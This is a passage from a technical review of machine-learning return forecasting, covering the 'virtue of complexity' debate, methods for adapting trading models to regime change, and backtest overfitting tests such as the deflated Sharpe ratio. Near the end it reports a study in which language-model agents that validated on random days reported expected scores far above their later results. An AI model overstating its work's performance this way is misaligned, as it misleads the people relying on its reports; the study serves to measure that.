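None of these objections requires the market to change. Coqueret and Laguerre added concept drift to the theory. Let c be the number of parameters per observation, σ² the variance of the noise, S the sum of the squared coefficients after the change, and D the squared distance between the old and new coefficients. If there is no penalty, the model includes every relevant predictor, and the features are unrelated to each other with a variance of 1, the avoidable squared error approaches

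- σ²·c/(1 − c) + D, when c is below 1;
- σ²/(c − 1) + D/c + (1 − 1/c)·S, when c is above 1.

With σ² = 1 and S = 0.1, a perfect forecast would explain about 9% of the variance of returns, which is generous for monthly data. If every coefficient changes sign, the distance between the old and new coefficients is twice their length, so D is 4S, or 0.4.

| Model | Link unchanged | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|
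| c = 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.400 |
| c = 50 | 0.118 | 0.126 |
| Forecast of zero | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The reversal adds 0.4 to the smaller model's error but only 0.008 to the huge model's, because the huge model's forecasts are close to zero. Those forecasts have a variance of about 0.022, more than nine-tenths of it fitted noise, and they are worse than a forecast of zero even when the link doesn't change. By this formula, a model with c above 1 and no penalty beats a forecast of zero only if the predictable part of returns has a larger variance than the noise. A suitable penalty would remove that handicap, and Nagel's analysis shows that real features are far from unrelated over time. The table therefore illustrates the mechanism but does not estimate actual losses.

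Small forecasts also don't protect a trader from betting in the wrong direction. Coqueret and Laguerre prove that, for unrelated features, the strategy's expected return is proportional to the sum of the products of the old and new coefficients. If that sum is zero, so is the expected return. If every coefficient changes sign but keeps its size, the expected loss is as large as the profit would have been had the coefficients stayed the same.

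They then reran the strategy with 600 features and 12-month windows. With γ = 2 and a light penalty, it earned about 4% a month over the full sample, but 7.24% in 2005–2019 and 0.52% in 1975–1989. Coqueret and Laguerre estimate its volatility at more than 100% a year, and the best Sharpe ratio they found for the full sample was 0.3, compared with 0.44 for holding the market.

Returns also depended on the choice of bandwidth. An investor who used the value that had worked best in the previous 15 years would have lost 6.78% a month in 1960–1974, when the best value in hindsight earned 6.73%. Larger bandwidths gave steadier results but pulled the average return towards zero. With a stronger penalty, the linear model on the original predictors earned 6.40% a month over the full sample, slightly more than the large model's 5.75%.

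Drift is a plausible cause of the uneven results, but luck could explain much of them. With a volatility of 120% a year, an average over 15 years has a standard error of about 2.6% a month. The gap between the two highlighted periods is less than two standard errors, and those are two of six periods. Coqueret and Laguerre also used the fitted coefficients to simulate returns without drift, and the strategy earned much more on them. But the simulated returns contained no random noise, so the experiment probably overstates how much drift reduces earnings.

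### Kelly and Malamud's reply

Kelly and Malamud, two of the original researchers, responded in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (2025). They maintain that the challenges have little bearing on their theory or findings. Much of their reply depends on the difference between nominal complexity, which is the number of parameters, and effective complexity, which accounts for shrinkage.

According to Nagel, they argue that averaging many simple models, as Buncic does, produces a complex model. A thousand models with two features each, for example, use 2,000 features in total. This is a fair point, so Buncic's result doesn't show that small models are enough. But it also makes the virtue of complexity harder to test, since a simple method that works well can count as a complex one.

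To show that the predictors matter, Kelly and Malamud ran the model on artificial predictors that were as persistent as the real ones but had constant volatility, and the performance disappeared. Nagel replies that constant volatility removes the volatility timing the strategy depends on. When his artificial predictors kept the changing volatility, the performance remained. The two tests are compatible, and together they suggest that the strategy depends more on the predictors' volatility than on their values.

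Kelly and Malamud also object that Nagel's momentum formula was derived from their model and didn't exist before it. This is relevant to whether an investor in 1950 could have known the rule, but it doesn't address the artificial-data tests, in which the model produced much the same rule whether or not the rule was profitable.

### The 2026 re-examination

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, tested an even simpler explanation. They proved that if the features have no real link to returns, the best ridge penalty is infinite. With that penalty, a model with an intercept each month forecasts the average return of its training window.

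The data fit this well. With an intercept, 12,000 features and 12-month windows, the strategy's returns had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a simple strategy that uses the past 12 months' average return as its forecast. Controlling for the simple strategy reduced the t-statistic of the large model's alpha from 2.91 to 1.16. When Guo and colleagues chose the penalty using only past data, they selected the heaviest one available in 48% of months. The typical model had about 2.5 effective parameters, including the intercept.

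Guo and colleagues also explain how the original model worked without an intercept. Kelly and Malamud had defended leaving it out on the grounds that the average monthly return is close to zero, at 0.7%. But the regressions used returns divided by their volatility, which averaged 0.16 standard deviations a month, five standard errors above zero. Over 12 months the features barely move, so their average level can act as an intercept. When Guo and colleagues subtracted that average from the features and still left out the intercept, the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.46 to 0.12.

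Another test replaced each window's features with those from a randomly chosen stretch of other months. The model with the real features had a Sharpe ratio of 0.43, and about two-thirds of the 100 randomised versions did better. The 12-month average itself timed the market well in 1931–1974 but not in 1975–2020, when its Sharpe ratio was 0.35, compared with 0.56 for the market.

The explanation is less complete for Kelly and colleagues' original model, which has no intercept. Its returns have a correlation of only about 0.5 with those of the 12-month average, and its alpha has a t-statistic of 1.8 after controlling for the average's returns. The model may contain a weak signal, although Nagel's volatility timing could also explain the result. *Virtue or Mirage?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, applied the method to exchange rates and found modest gains limited to particular cases.

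### Models pretrained on other series

Pretrained time-series networks address the shortage of data by training first on many kinds of series, so a short market window only has to adjust the network's parameters rather than determine them all. This partly answers Nagel's objection about 12 observations and 12,000 unknowns. Where the market data are uninformative, an ordinary large regression falls back on small coefficients, while a pretrained network falls back on patterns from other series. Those patterns help only if returns share them, and they don't help if the link between past and future returns changes. For example, the TimesFM strategy in *Trading with the Devil* declined despite pretraining, although the cause is uncertain.

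### What both sides accept

Neither side thinks that having more parameters than observations is an error in itself. Guo and colleagues call double descent a real statistical phenomenon and found it in stock returns. Nagel expects a large model with suitable shrinkage to generally outperform a small one that arbitrarily leaves out relevant predictors. He disputes the claim that complexity can extract a substantial signal from a year of monthly returns.

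Both sides also agree that the number of parameters is a poor measure of a model's complexity, and that limited data restrict what a model can learn. Models that predict thousands of individual shares have more data to learn from each month. In work on such models by Kelly, Malamud and co-authors, 30-year training windows gave substantially higher Sharpe ratios than 12-month ones, and Nagel accepts this as a sign that the models learned real patterns. In market timing, the 12-month window did best. Nagel argues that switching from monthly to daily returns would add observations but little information, because slow-moving predictors such as dividend yields would still take decades to move through their range.

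## Can a model be made to adapt, or to withstand the change?

Besides choosing a training window and a model size, researchers have tried changing the model's inputs, the information it has about the current regime, its weights after it starts trading, and the loss it minimises in training. Most of these methods handle changes in the size of market moves better than changes in the relationship between inputs and returns.

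### Returns and fractional differencing

The simplest remedy is to train on returns, which stay in much the same range while prices drift far from their old levels. But a daily return doesn't show where the price stands relative to its past, and rules that bet on trends or on reversion to a long-run average depend on that information.

Fractional differencing is a compromise. Write L for the operation that moves a series back by one day, so that L·p(t) = p(t − 1). If p is the logarithm of the price, the daily log return is (1 − L)·p(t). Fractional differencing raises 1 − L to a power d between 0 and 1, which gives a weighted sum of all past prices:

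(1 − L)^d·p(t) = w(0)·p(t) + w(1)·p(t − 1) + w(2)·p(t − 2) + …,

where w(0) = 1 and w(k) = −w(k − 1)·(d − k + 1)/k.

With d = 1 the weights are 1, −1 and then zeros, which gives the ordinary log return. With d = 0.6 they are 1, −0.6, −0.12, −0.056, −0.034, shrinking towards zero without reaching it. If the price jumps by 1% and stays there, the log return is 1% that day and zero afterwards. The series with d = 0.6 rises by 1% that day and is still up by 0.40% a day later, 0.07% after 20 trading days and 0.03% after 100.

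Clive Granger and Roselyne Joyeux introduced the method in 1980, and Marcos López de Prado popularised it among quantitative traders in a 2018 textbook. He recommended using the smallest d at which a standard statistical test rejects a random walk, but this d can be too small. If log prices follow a random walk, the transformed series is stationary only when d is above 0.5, yet with enough data the test can reject a random walk at lower values. Past prices also don't help predict the next return in a pure random walk, so preserving memory of them adds inputs but no signal.

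### Instance normalisation

Returns still vary in scale, since a calm month may have daily moves of 0.5% and a crash month moves of 3%. Reversible instance normalisation, which Taesung Kim and colleagues introduced in 2022, rescales each input window by its own mean m and standard deviation s. The network f receives z = (x − m)/s, and the final forecast reverses the scaling:

forecast = m + s·f(z).

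If a calm month and a crash month follow the same path apart from their scale, normalizing each month by its own scale gives the network identical inputs for both. This removes the covariate shift caused by changes in scale.

*DoubleAdapt* (Zhao, Kong and Shen, 2023) warns that normalisation can destroy the mean and standard deviation, which may be useful to a forecaster. Adding the mean back at the end creates another problem for returns, because a network that outputs zero then forecasts the window's average return, which is a momentum rule. With a 96-day window and daily volatility of 1%, that average has a standard error of 0.10%, more than three times the S&P 500's average daily return. The method therefore suits series whose level persists, such as electricity demand, better than it suits returns.

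### Volatility targeting

Volatility targeting applies the same idea to the size of the bet. If the policy's output is z, between −1 and +1, the position is

z·σ*/σ̂,

where σ* is the volatility the trader wants and σ̂ is an estimate from recent returns. With a target of 15% a year, a full position in an asset with 10% volatility is 1.5 times the capital assigned to it. If volatility rises to 30%, the position falls to half the capital.

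The volatility estimate always lags. DeePM, by Wood and colleagues, uses a weighted average of squared returns with a span of 63 days. If daily volatility jumps from 1% to 3%, this estimate reaches only about 1.5% after five trading days, so positions are about twice as large as intended during what may be the worst week. After a month they are still about 1.4 times too large. Adjusting positions for volatility also costs money, because the trader has to buy and sell even when the forecast hasn't changed.

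*Few-Shot Learning Patterns in Financial Time-Series for Trend-Following Strategies* (Wood, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) reports results for a standard trend rule that buys futures contracts whose prices rose over the past year and sells short those whose prices fell. The rule uses volatility targeting, which adjusts position sizes to keep risk steady. Across 50 contracts and before trading costs, its Sharpe ratio was 1.01 for 1995–2023 but only 0.23 for 2018–2023. Some of the fall may be luck, since a five-year Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.45. Still, volatility targeting did not protect the rule when trends became less reliable.

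Using returns, normalising inputs and targeting volatility all address changes in scale, but not concept drift. If bad days start to lead to further falls instead of rebounds, the normalised inputs and the volatility estimate hardly change, so a policy that buys after falls keeps buying at the same size even though that is now the wrong bet.

### Detecting a change of regime

A network can learn a separate rule for each regime if its inputs identify the regime. Hidden Markov models, such as Hamilton's model of expansions and recessions, can supply that input by estimating the probability of each regime as new data arrive. These probabilities help only if what tends to follow a given input also differs between regimes.

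Change-point detection doesn't require a fixed list of regimes. It tests whether a recent stretch of data fits one pattern throughout or a switch from one pattern to another. The 2023 paper on trend-following fits both descriptions to each stretch using Gaussian processes, which are probability models for curves, and calculates a severity score:

severity = L(switch)/(L(switch) + L(no switch)),

where L is the likelihood of the data under each description. A score near 1 means that the switch fits much better. Wood and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a network's returns improved when its inputs included the timing and severity of such changes.

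Every detector has to trade late detection against false alarms. A classic method, the cumulative sum test, keeps a running score of the evidence for a change:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + log[P(r(t) | new)/P(r(t) | old)]).

Each return r(t) raises the score if it is more probable under the new regime and lowers it otherwise. The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes.

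The table gives approximate average delays in trading days, for normally distributed returns with an initial daily volatility of 1%.

| Change to detect | One false alarm a year | One false alarm in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Average daily return falls from 0.03% to −0.03% | 145 | 640 |
| Daily volatility doubles | Under a week | About a week |

These figures are optimistic, because they assume that the analyst knows the exact distribution of returns before and after the change. Even so, detecting a shift from a good market to a bad one takes two and a half years if the trader tolerates only one false alarm a decade. Tolerating one a year cuts the wait to seven months, but each false alarm may trigger a costly change of strategy. Because these shifts take so long to detect, regime detectors in practice mostly detect changes in volatility.

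Some systems train several expert policies for different conditions and use a detector to choose among them. Asadi and Safabakhsh (2026), in *Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching*, describe a trade-off in this approach. A slow detector keeps the wrong expert after a change, and a fast one switches needlessly. Their system looks up how each expert performed in similar past conditions and has a language model choose one. In their stock-market test, it achieved a Sharpe ratio of 0.96, compared with 0.74 for the best single expert. They also note that the networks that usually make this choice often give most weight to an unsuitable expert in a regime missing from the training data.

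### Retraining on a schedule

Many traders respond to changing data by retraining their models. *When to Retrain* (2026), a study of machine learning on data streams in general, distinguishes models that stay frozen between retrainings from models that also update on every new observation. It also separates abrupt, gradual and recurring drift. Retraining works best when drift is gradual, because recent data still resemble current data.

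Regular refitting can work badly when drift recurs. Suppose the link between falls and rebounds reverses every six months, and a trader refits a one-parameter model of that link at the start of each month on the last six months of data. In the first month after a reversal, the training data all come from the old market. The policy bets the wrong way for three months, makes no bet in the fourth and bets the right way for two. If each position is proportional to the forecast, the policy loses money overall. A model fitted to many years of both markets would forecast roughly zero and lose almost nothing.

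How often a model is retrained also matters less than one might expect. In DeePM, Wood and colleagues retrained their network only every five years and still reported profits after costs in 2020–2025, while the TimesFM strategy declined despite weekly retraining.

### Predicting the next month's data

Retraining on recent data always lags behind a changing market. In *DDG-DA*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) tried to forecast the changes. They argue that most drift is gradual and partly predictable, so a model can learn which past data will most resemble the next month's.

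Each month their method starts with a limited stretch of history, two years in their example. A small network assigns a weight to each past observation. The method then fits a linear regression with those weights, which has an exact solution:

φ = (XᵀQX)⁻¹XᵀQy,

where X holds the inputs, y the returns that followed and Q the weights. Next it measures the regression's squared error on the following month. Because the solution is an explicit formula, gradient descent can calculate how a change in each weight would have changed that error, and can adjust the weighting network accordingly. Once the network has learned from many such months, the trader uses its weights to train any forecasting model.

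Li and colleagues trained the weighting network on months from 2011 to 2015 and tested it on share-price forecasts from 2016 to 2020. With LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, the Sharpe ratio was 2.41, compared with 1.51 for retraining on equally weighted data. With six other forecasting models, the Sharpe ratio gain over equal weighting ranged from 0.05 to 0.42. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the pattern of drift stays the same, an assumption that may fail if markets start to change faster or in a different way.

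The gain did not fully carry over to another test. Zhao and colleagues compared the method with plain retraining on two groups of Chinese shares and four kinds of network. They measured the information coefficient, the average daily correlation across shares between forecasts and the returns that followed. The method's coefficient was slightly lower than plain retraining's in all eight comparisons, but its simulated returns were higher in six. The two papers used different inputs and amounts of history, so the second doesn't refute the first, but it suggests that the benefit depends on the set-up.

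### Learning how to update

Zhao and colleagues built their method, DoubleAdapt, around incremental updates, which continue training the current network on only the latest data. If those data are unusual, a plain update makes the model worse.

DoubleAdapt uses meta-learning, which means training a system on many past updates so that new updates work better. It adjusts two things:

- **The data.** One component transforms the inputs and returns of the latest period, through simple learned formulas, so that they resemble the next period more closely. It applies the same input transformation to the new data and reverses the return transformation on the forecasts.
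- **The starting point.** A second component learns initial weights φ from which a single gradient step on the latest data gives a good forecaster.

The two-stage update for the starting point is

θ = φ − η·∇L_recent(φ), then φ ← φ − η′·∇L_next(θ).

The network trades with the weights θ. When the next period's returns arrive, the second step adjusts φ so that the first step would have produced better forecasts. The method uses the same error to update the data component.

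In a test from January 2017 to July 2020, DoubleAdapt had an information coefficient of 0.0687 with a recurrent network on the 300 largest Chinese shares, compared with 0.0629 for full retraining and 0.0633 for plain incremental updates. It had the highest coefficient and the highest simulated return in all eight combinations of network and share group. The margin is modest, though, and the coefficient varied enough from day to day that its average over the test has a standard error of about 0.004. On the next 500 largest shares, DoubleAdapt's coefficient was higher than full retraining's by at most 0.002 for three of the four networks.

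The verdict in this comparison also depends heavily on the choice of measure. Plain incremental updates had a lower coefficient than full retraining in six of the eight combinations but a higher return in seven. No version can respond to a reversal before returns from the new market arrive, and Zhao and colleagues accept that an abrupt shift can make the latest data misleading.

### Looking up similar episodes

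X-Trend, the network in the 2023 trend-following paper, adapts without changing its weights. It is an example of few-shot learning, in which a model uses a handful of examples to handle a situation it has seldom met. For each forecast, the system draws 10 to 30 earlier episodes at random from 50 futures markets. It encodes each episode as a key k, which summarises what the market looked like, and a value v, which also reflects the returns that followed. It encodes the current market as a query q. The network then combines the values, giving episode j the weight

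exp(q·k(j))/Σ exp(q·k(i)),

apart from a scaling constant and learned adjustments to q and k. Episodes that resemble the present therefore count most. A change in the market can alter the forecast at once, since the query changes with the latest prices.

Wood and colleagues highlight their retrieval system's Sharpe ratio of 2.70 in 2018–2023, which was 18.9% higher than the 2.27 of a similar network without retrieval. The system also recovered from its losses at the start of the pandemic in 162 trading days, compared with 254 for the other network. But 2.70 was the best result from 27 versions, which averaged about 2.40 and went as low as 2.21. The network without retrieval reached 2.43 when trained with a different loss function. The tests also leave out trading costs, so all these ratios are much higher than a trader could achieve.

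The same experiments test whether change-point detection helps. Some versions used episodes that began and ended at detected changes, and others used episodes of fixed length. The detected episodes did better in seven of twelve matched pairs, with an average gain of 0.10 in the Sharpe ratio, which is weak evidence that detection helps.

In a harder test, the system traded 20 contracts that were not in its training data. It earned an average Sharpe ratio of 0.47 in 2018–2023, while the network without retrieval lost money. But Wood and colleagues attribute most of that gain to the loss function, not to retrieval.

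### Adapting at test time

The updates described so far require later returns. Test-time adaptation uses only new inputs, so it can act before any outcome arrives. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series*, tested it on SPY and QQQ, exchange-traded funds that track the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq-100, and on the euro–dollar exchange rate. They trained a small network on data from 2000 to 2016 to forecast whether each series would rise or fall the next day, tuned it on 2017–2019 and tested it on 2020–2025.

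The network contained batch normalisation layers, which subtract a mean μ from each internal signal u and divide by a standard deviation σ, both calculated in training, and then apply a learned scale γ and shift β:

output = γ·(u − μ)/σ + β.

The mildest adaptation replaced μ and σ with values from the latest 64 input windows. A more aggressive one updated γ and β with gradient steps. The outcomes needed to calculate forecast errors were unavailable, so its training objective favored confident forecasts that stayed stable when the inputs changed slightly. The table gives the percentage of days on which each version forecast the direction correctly.

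| Version | SPY | QQQ | EUR/USD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 50.4 | 50.3 | 51.6 |
| New μ and σ | 49.8 | 52.5 | 52.0 |
| Retrained γ and β | 51.2 | 46.3 | 51.6 |

Wu and colleagues recommend the simple refresh of μ and σ as the default and warn that the aggressive version can hurt performance. The aggressive version's 46.3% accuracy on QQQ supports the warning. With about 1,500 test days, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so 46.3% is clearly worse than a coin toss. On SPY its accuracy rose, but its forecast loss was significantly worse, plausibly because it learned to be overconfident. If a model is right 51% of the time and its stated confidence rises from 51% to 70%, its average log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, rises from 0.693 to about 0.772.

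The evidence for the simple refresh is weaker than the recommendation suggests. Its accuracy was always within about 2 percentage points of the frozen network's, and was slightly lower on SPY. A statistical test of forecast losses favoured the refresh on SPY and QQQ. For the exchange rate, the paper reports a significant improvement, but the test statistic has the opposite sign, which by the paper's convention means the refresh made forecasts worse. In a simple backtest on SPY, the refresh more than doubled both return and volatility, so much of the extra profit may have come from holding larger positions in a rising market.

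The refresh corrects the scale of internal signals, as instance normalisation does for inputs. When Wu and colleagues changed the seasonal pattern in a separate test on electricity-transformer data, the out-of-sample R² was −20.8 even after the refresh. The refresh also can't respond to concept drift, because it uses only inputs.

### Training for the worst periods

DeePM takes a different approach. Instead of adapting after a change, it tries to learn a policy that holds up in the worst stretches of its training history. Researchers call this worst-group training. Wood and colleagues divide history into windows of about a quarter, calculate a Sharpe ratio SR(b) for each window b, and minimise

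L(θ) = −SR(all) − λ·SoftMin(SR(1), …, SR(B)),

where SR(all) is the ratio over all the windows together and

SoftMin = −τ·log[(1/B)·Σ exp(−SR(b)/τ)].

SoftMin is a smooth version of the minimum, and it follows the single worst window more closely as τ gets smaller. For example, if three windows have ratios of 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, SoftMin with τ = 0.2 is −0.03, and the worst window gets 79% of the gradient weight. With τ = 1, SoftMin is 0.07, close to the average of 0.10, and the worst window gets 44%. Training on SoftMin resembles a contest with an opponent who can give bad windows extra weight.

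The network trades 50 futures and currency contracts using only daily closing prices from 1990 onwards. It combines each contract's history with day-old signals from the other contracts and a fixed map of economic links, such as the one between energy and inflation. Wood and colleagues tested it in five-year blocks from 2010 to 2025, averaging the positions of the best 25 of 50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. After estimated costs, its Sharpe ratio was 0.93, compared with 0.50 for holding all the contracts at equal risk and 0.45 for a simple trend rule.

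To find out what produced the gain, they changed one component at a time.

| Version | Sharpe ratio after costs | Largest loss from a peak | Average holding period (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.93 | 16.0% | 7.1 |
| No worst-window term | 0.68 | 13.0% | 18.4 |
| Milder term, τ = 1 | 0.85 | 15.5% | 6.9 |
| Harsher term, τ = 0.05 | 0.83 | 16.7% | 8.1 |
| No map of economic links | 0.79 | 19.8% | 7.5 |
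| Best single network | 0.72 | 16.8% | 6.6 |
| Training without costs | 0.56 | 32.1% | 4.9 |
| Training with full costs | 0.70 | 16.4% | 19.0 |

Wood and colleagues call the choice of objective the most important part of the design. Removing the worst-window term lowered the ratio by 0.25, more than removing the economic map did. But leaving trading costs out of training lowered it by 0.37, so including them mattered at least as much.

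The table also casts doubt on the idea that the term works by limiting bad losses, because the largest loss was smaller without it. Wood and colleagues explain that without the term, the network held positions for a long time to avoid costs, which made it behave more like a passive investor. The term seems to have made the policy more active and more profitable on average.

The statistical evidence is moderate. If the returns of the versions with and without the term were correlated at 0.7, the gap of 0.25 over sixteen years would be about 1.3 standard errors. The full model's gain over equal-risk holding had a t-statistic of 1.85. In 2020–2025, the hardest test of robustness, the model earned 0.79 against 0.37 for equal-risk holding, but the t-statistic of that gain was only 1.16.

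Researchers can also apply the idea when choosing a model's settings. Le Grice (2026), in *Tabular Deep Learning for Algorithmic Trading*, tuned models of about 300 large US shares to perform well in three market regimes. The best combination had a Sharpe ratio of 2.44, but the test lasted only four quarters, and a Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of about 1.

### A regime that no history contains

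Worst-window training can only give extra weight to periods in the training data. DeePM's data started in 1990, when shares and bonds also tended to move together, so its training included something similar to 2022, when both fell. A crisis unlike anything in the data would have no windows to reweight. The same limit applies to retrieving past episodes and to other methods that reweight history. Even the simulated scenarios that Bendatu and Lu use in training come from a library based on earlier shocks. Poudel's proof that no learner can do well in every unseen crisis applies to all these methods.

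Remedies that react to the new data do somewhat better. Two examples are volatility targeting and retraining, though neither helps much on the first day of a new regime. Volatility targeting cuts positions in any turbulent market, whatever the cause, but it acts late. A retrained model eventually learns a new relationship if the regime lasts long enough, but learning it can take years when signals are weak.

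Diversification helps on the first day because it doesn't require a correct forecast of what will change. If a policy holds 50 equally risky positions with uncorrelated returns, the portfolio's volatility is 14% of a single position's, so a reversed relationship in one market does limited damage. But correlations rise in a crisis, and at an average correlation of 0.3, the portfolio's volatility is 56% of a single position's. Diversification therefore protects much less against a forced sale that hits every position at once than against separate failures.

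Position limits give some protection against changes that a model doesn't foresee. In August 2007, a fund that had borrowed enough to match its 1998 returns with Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy would have lost about 30% in three days of unforeseen selling. A limit of twice the unborrowed size would have kept the loss to about 14%. It would also have halved the fund's profit in ordinary months, so funds under pressure to match past returns are tempted to raise their limits as a pattern fades.

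## Why do backtests promise more than trading delivers?

Almost every Sharpe ratio in the preceding sections comes from a backtest, including DeePM's 0.93. Traders who act on a backtest usually earn less than it showed, even when nobody has cheated. The record may be too short to be reliable, the researcher may have kept the luckiest of many attempts, or information from the test period may have leaked into training. The market may also have changed since.

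### How long a track record has to be

Over Y years, the average annual return has a standard error equal to the annual volatility divided by √Y. Dividing the average excess return by this error gives

t ≈ SR·√Y,

where SR is the annual Sharpe ratio. Researchers usually want a t-statistic of at least 2. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5, like the S&P 500 in Engle's figures, needs 16 years to reach that on average, and even then bad luck leaves it short half the time. For an 80% chance of passing, it needs about 32 years.

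Few regimes last that long. By Hamilton's figures, the average US expansion lasted five years, and over five years this strategy would reach a t-statistic of only 1.1. A longer backtest gives a more precise estimate of performance, but it includes more years in which the market worked differently.

Counting trades instead of years doesn't help. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) found that positions opened on the same day share that day's market move, so treating each one as separate evidence made confidence intervals about 2.5 times too narrow. This is equivalent to overstating the amount of data sixfold. Frequent trading shortens the wait for statistically significant results only if it raises the annual Sharpe ratio. A firm with a ratio of 6 would need about six weeks.

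A moderately good record proves little about a strategy. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) tested strategies on 39 exchange-traded funds from 2017 to 2025. A trend-following rule, one of the best-documented strategies in finance, returned 55% with a Sharpe ratio of 0.49, which gives a t-statistic of about 1.5. A portfolio with random weights had a higher Sharpe ratio, 0.55.

### The best of many worthless strategies

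A researcher who tests one worthless strategy measures a Sharpe ratio of zero on average. One who tests a hundred and keeps the best measures something much higher. In a backtest of Y years, the ratios of worthless strategies scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√Y, and the expected best of N independent ones is about

(1/√Y)·[(1 − γ)·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))].

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, e is about 2.718, and γ is about 0.577. For N = 100, the expression in square brackets is 2.53.

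| Worthless strategies tried | Best Sharpe ratio, 5-year backtest | Best Sharpe ratio, 20-year backtest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 1.73 | 0.86 |

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues calculated in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) that if you test 45 independent strategies with no real edge on five years of data, the best one has an expected backtest Sharpe ratio of 1. They note that analysts rarely report how many versions they tried, so an investor can't tell whether a ratio of 1 is impressive. Real attempts are seldom independent, however. A thousand versions of one moving-average rule make similar trades, so they inflate the best result less than a thousand independent strategies would.

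### The deflated Sharpe ratio

David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado turned this calculation into a test. It compares the measured Sharpe ratio with SR₀, the best ratio that luck would be expected to produce in a search of the same size. SR₀ comes from the formula above, with the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios that the search actually found in place of 1/√Y. The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) is then

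DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀)·√(T − 1) / √(1 − s·SR + (k − 1)·SR²/4)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, T is the number of returns, s is their skewness (negative when large losses are more common than large gains) and k is their kurtosis. Both Sharpe ratios are per period, so daily if the returns are daily. A DSR of 0.95 means that a strategy whose true ratio equalled SR₀ would do this well only 5% of the time, and researchers usually treat it as the pass mark.

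The denominator corrects for heavy tails and lopsided returns, but the correction is small with daily data. For a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.7, even the kurtosis of 41 that Engle found for the S&P 500 widens the margin of error by only about 5%.

Gencay applied the test to proposals from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 language model, which produced 100 strategies for large US shares by combining approved building blocks such as momentum and trading volume. The system recorded every backtest, so the number of attempts (102, including a few reference strategies) was known exactly. The best proposal had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on data from 2017 to 2021, compared with 1.15 for holding all the shares equally.

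The standard error over five years is 0.45, and the threshold for that search was 1.21. The proposal's Sharpe ratio was therefore only 1.07 standard errors above the threshold, for a DSR of 0.86. With a threshold of zero, it would have been 3.8 standard errors above. In 2022–2025, which the search had not used, the proposal's Sharpe ratio was 0.18.

When Gencay repeated a smaller search five times, all five winners made money in 2022–2025, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70. All five failed the deflated Sharpe test, with scores of 0.15 to 0.29. They were also not clearly better than holding the shares at equal weights, which had a Sharpe ratio of 0.60 over the same years.

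A strategy that fails the test may still have value. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 in 2007–2016. That gives a t-statistic of 1.3, which is too low to establish from those ten years that shares pay a premium. The count of attempts can also be too low. Gencay's ledger omits the backtests by earlier researchers whose favourite indicators appear in the language model's training data.

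### The probability of backtest overfitting

The deflated Sharpe ratio applies to one result. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO), which Bailey, López de Prado and two co-authors devised, measures how well the researcher's method for selecting a strategy works. It uses the returns of every strategy tried, not just the best.

1. Divide the backtest period into 16 equal blocks. For five years of data, each lasts about four months.
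2. Choose eight blocks for selection and keep the other eight for checking. There are 12,870 ways to do this.
3. For each of them, find the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio in the selection blocks, and rank it against all the others in the checking blocks.
4. The PBO is the share of cases in which the winner ranks in the lower half.

If all the strategies are pure noise, the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is about 50% on average. In Gencay's test on 39 funds it was 80%, which he calculated before looking at the later data. The language model's best strategy in that test had a Sharpe ratio of 0.37 up to 2016 and −0.23 afterwards. The drop is consistent with the high PBO, but it is only about 1.3 standard errors, and Gencay acknowledges that PBO is a coarse measure with about 20 candidate strategies.

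But the PBO was only 1% for the strategy that fell from 1.69 to 0.18. Most of the other candidates lost money, so the winner beat them in nearly every split, but outranking losing strategies is weak evidence of profit. The PBO also can't detect a change in the market after the backtest ends, because the selection and checking blocks come from the same years.

### Validation days that contain the answers

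Neither test catches leakage. Gencay showed this by planting an input that contained the next day's return. The resulting strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 in the search period and 51.5 afterwards, and its DSR was 1.00. Those Sharpe ratios are too high to be credible, but a smaller leak can produce a plausible one.

Choosing validation days at random is a common source of leakage. Suppose a model learns to forecast a label, in this case an asset's return over the next 20 trading days. Monday's and Tuesday's labels share 19 of their 20 days, so they are nearly the same. If a random fifth of all days is held out, 96% of those days have at least one neighbouring day in the training set. The inputs also hardly change overnight, so a flexible model can match a held-out day to its neighbour and output the neighbour's label.

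Purging removes training examples whose labels overlap those in the validation set. Suppose each label covers the following 20 days and the validation block runs from day 501 to day 600. The validation labels then cover days 502 to 620, so purging drops training days 482–500 and 601–619. An embargo drops more training days after the block, because inputs such as a 60-day average still contain returns from the validation period.

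In December 2026, EconoTimes reported in *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* that choosing validation days at random had inflated the scores of AI trading models. Everesteer, a Budapest company that runs contests for trading models, describes its tests in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki, 2026). The company gave language-model agents historical futures data with the dates and contract names hidden. Each agent built a model to rank the contracts by their next 20-day return, adjusted for volatility, and reported how well it expected the model to do. Everesteer then scored the models on four later years by the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings.

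In 26 of the 28 runs where the agent validated on random days, it reported a score more than 0.2 above the later result. Most models later scored around 0.1, so those reported scores were roughly three times the later ones, or more. In the 115 runs where the agent validated on a later stretch of time, the median reported score was 0.009 below the later result.

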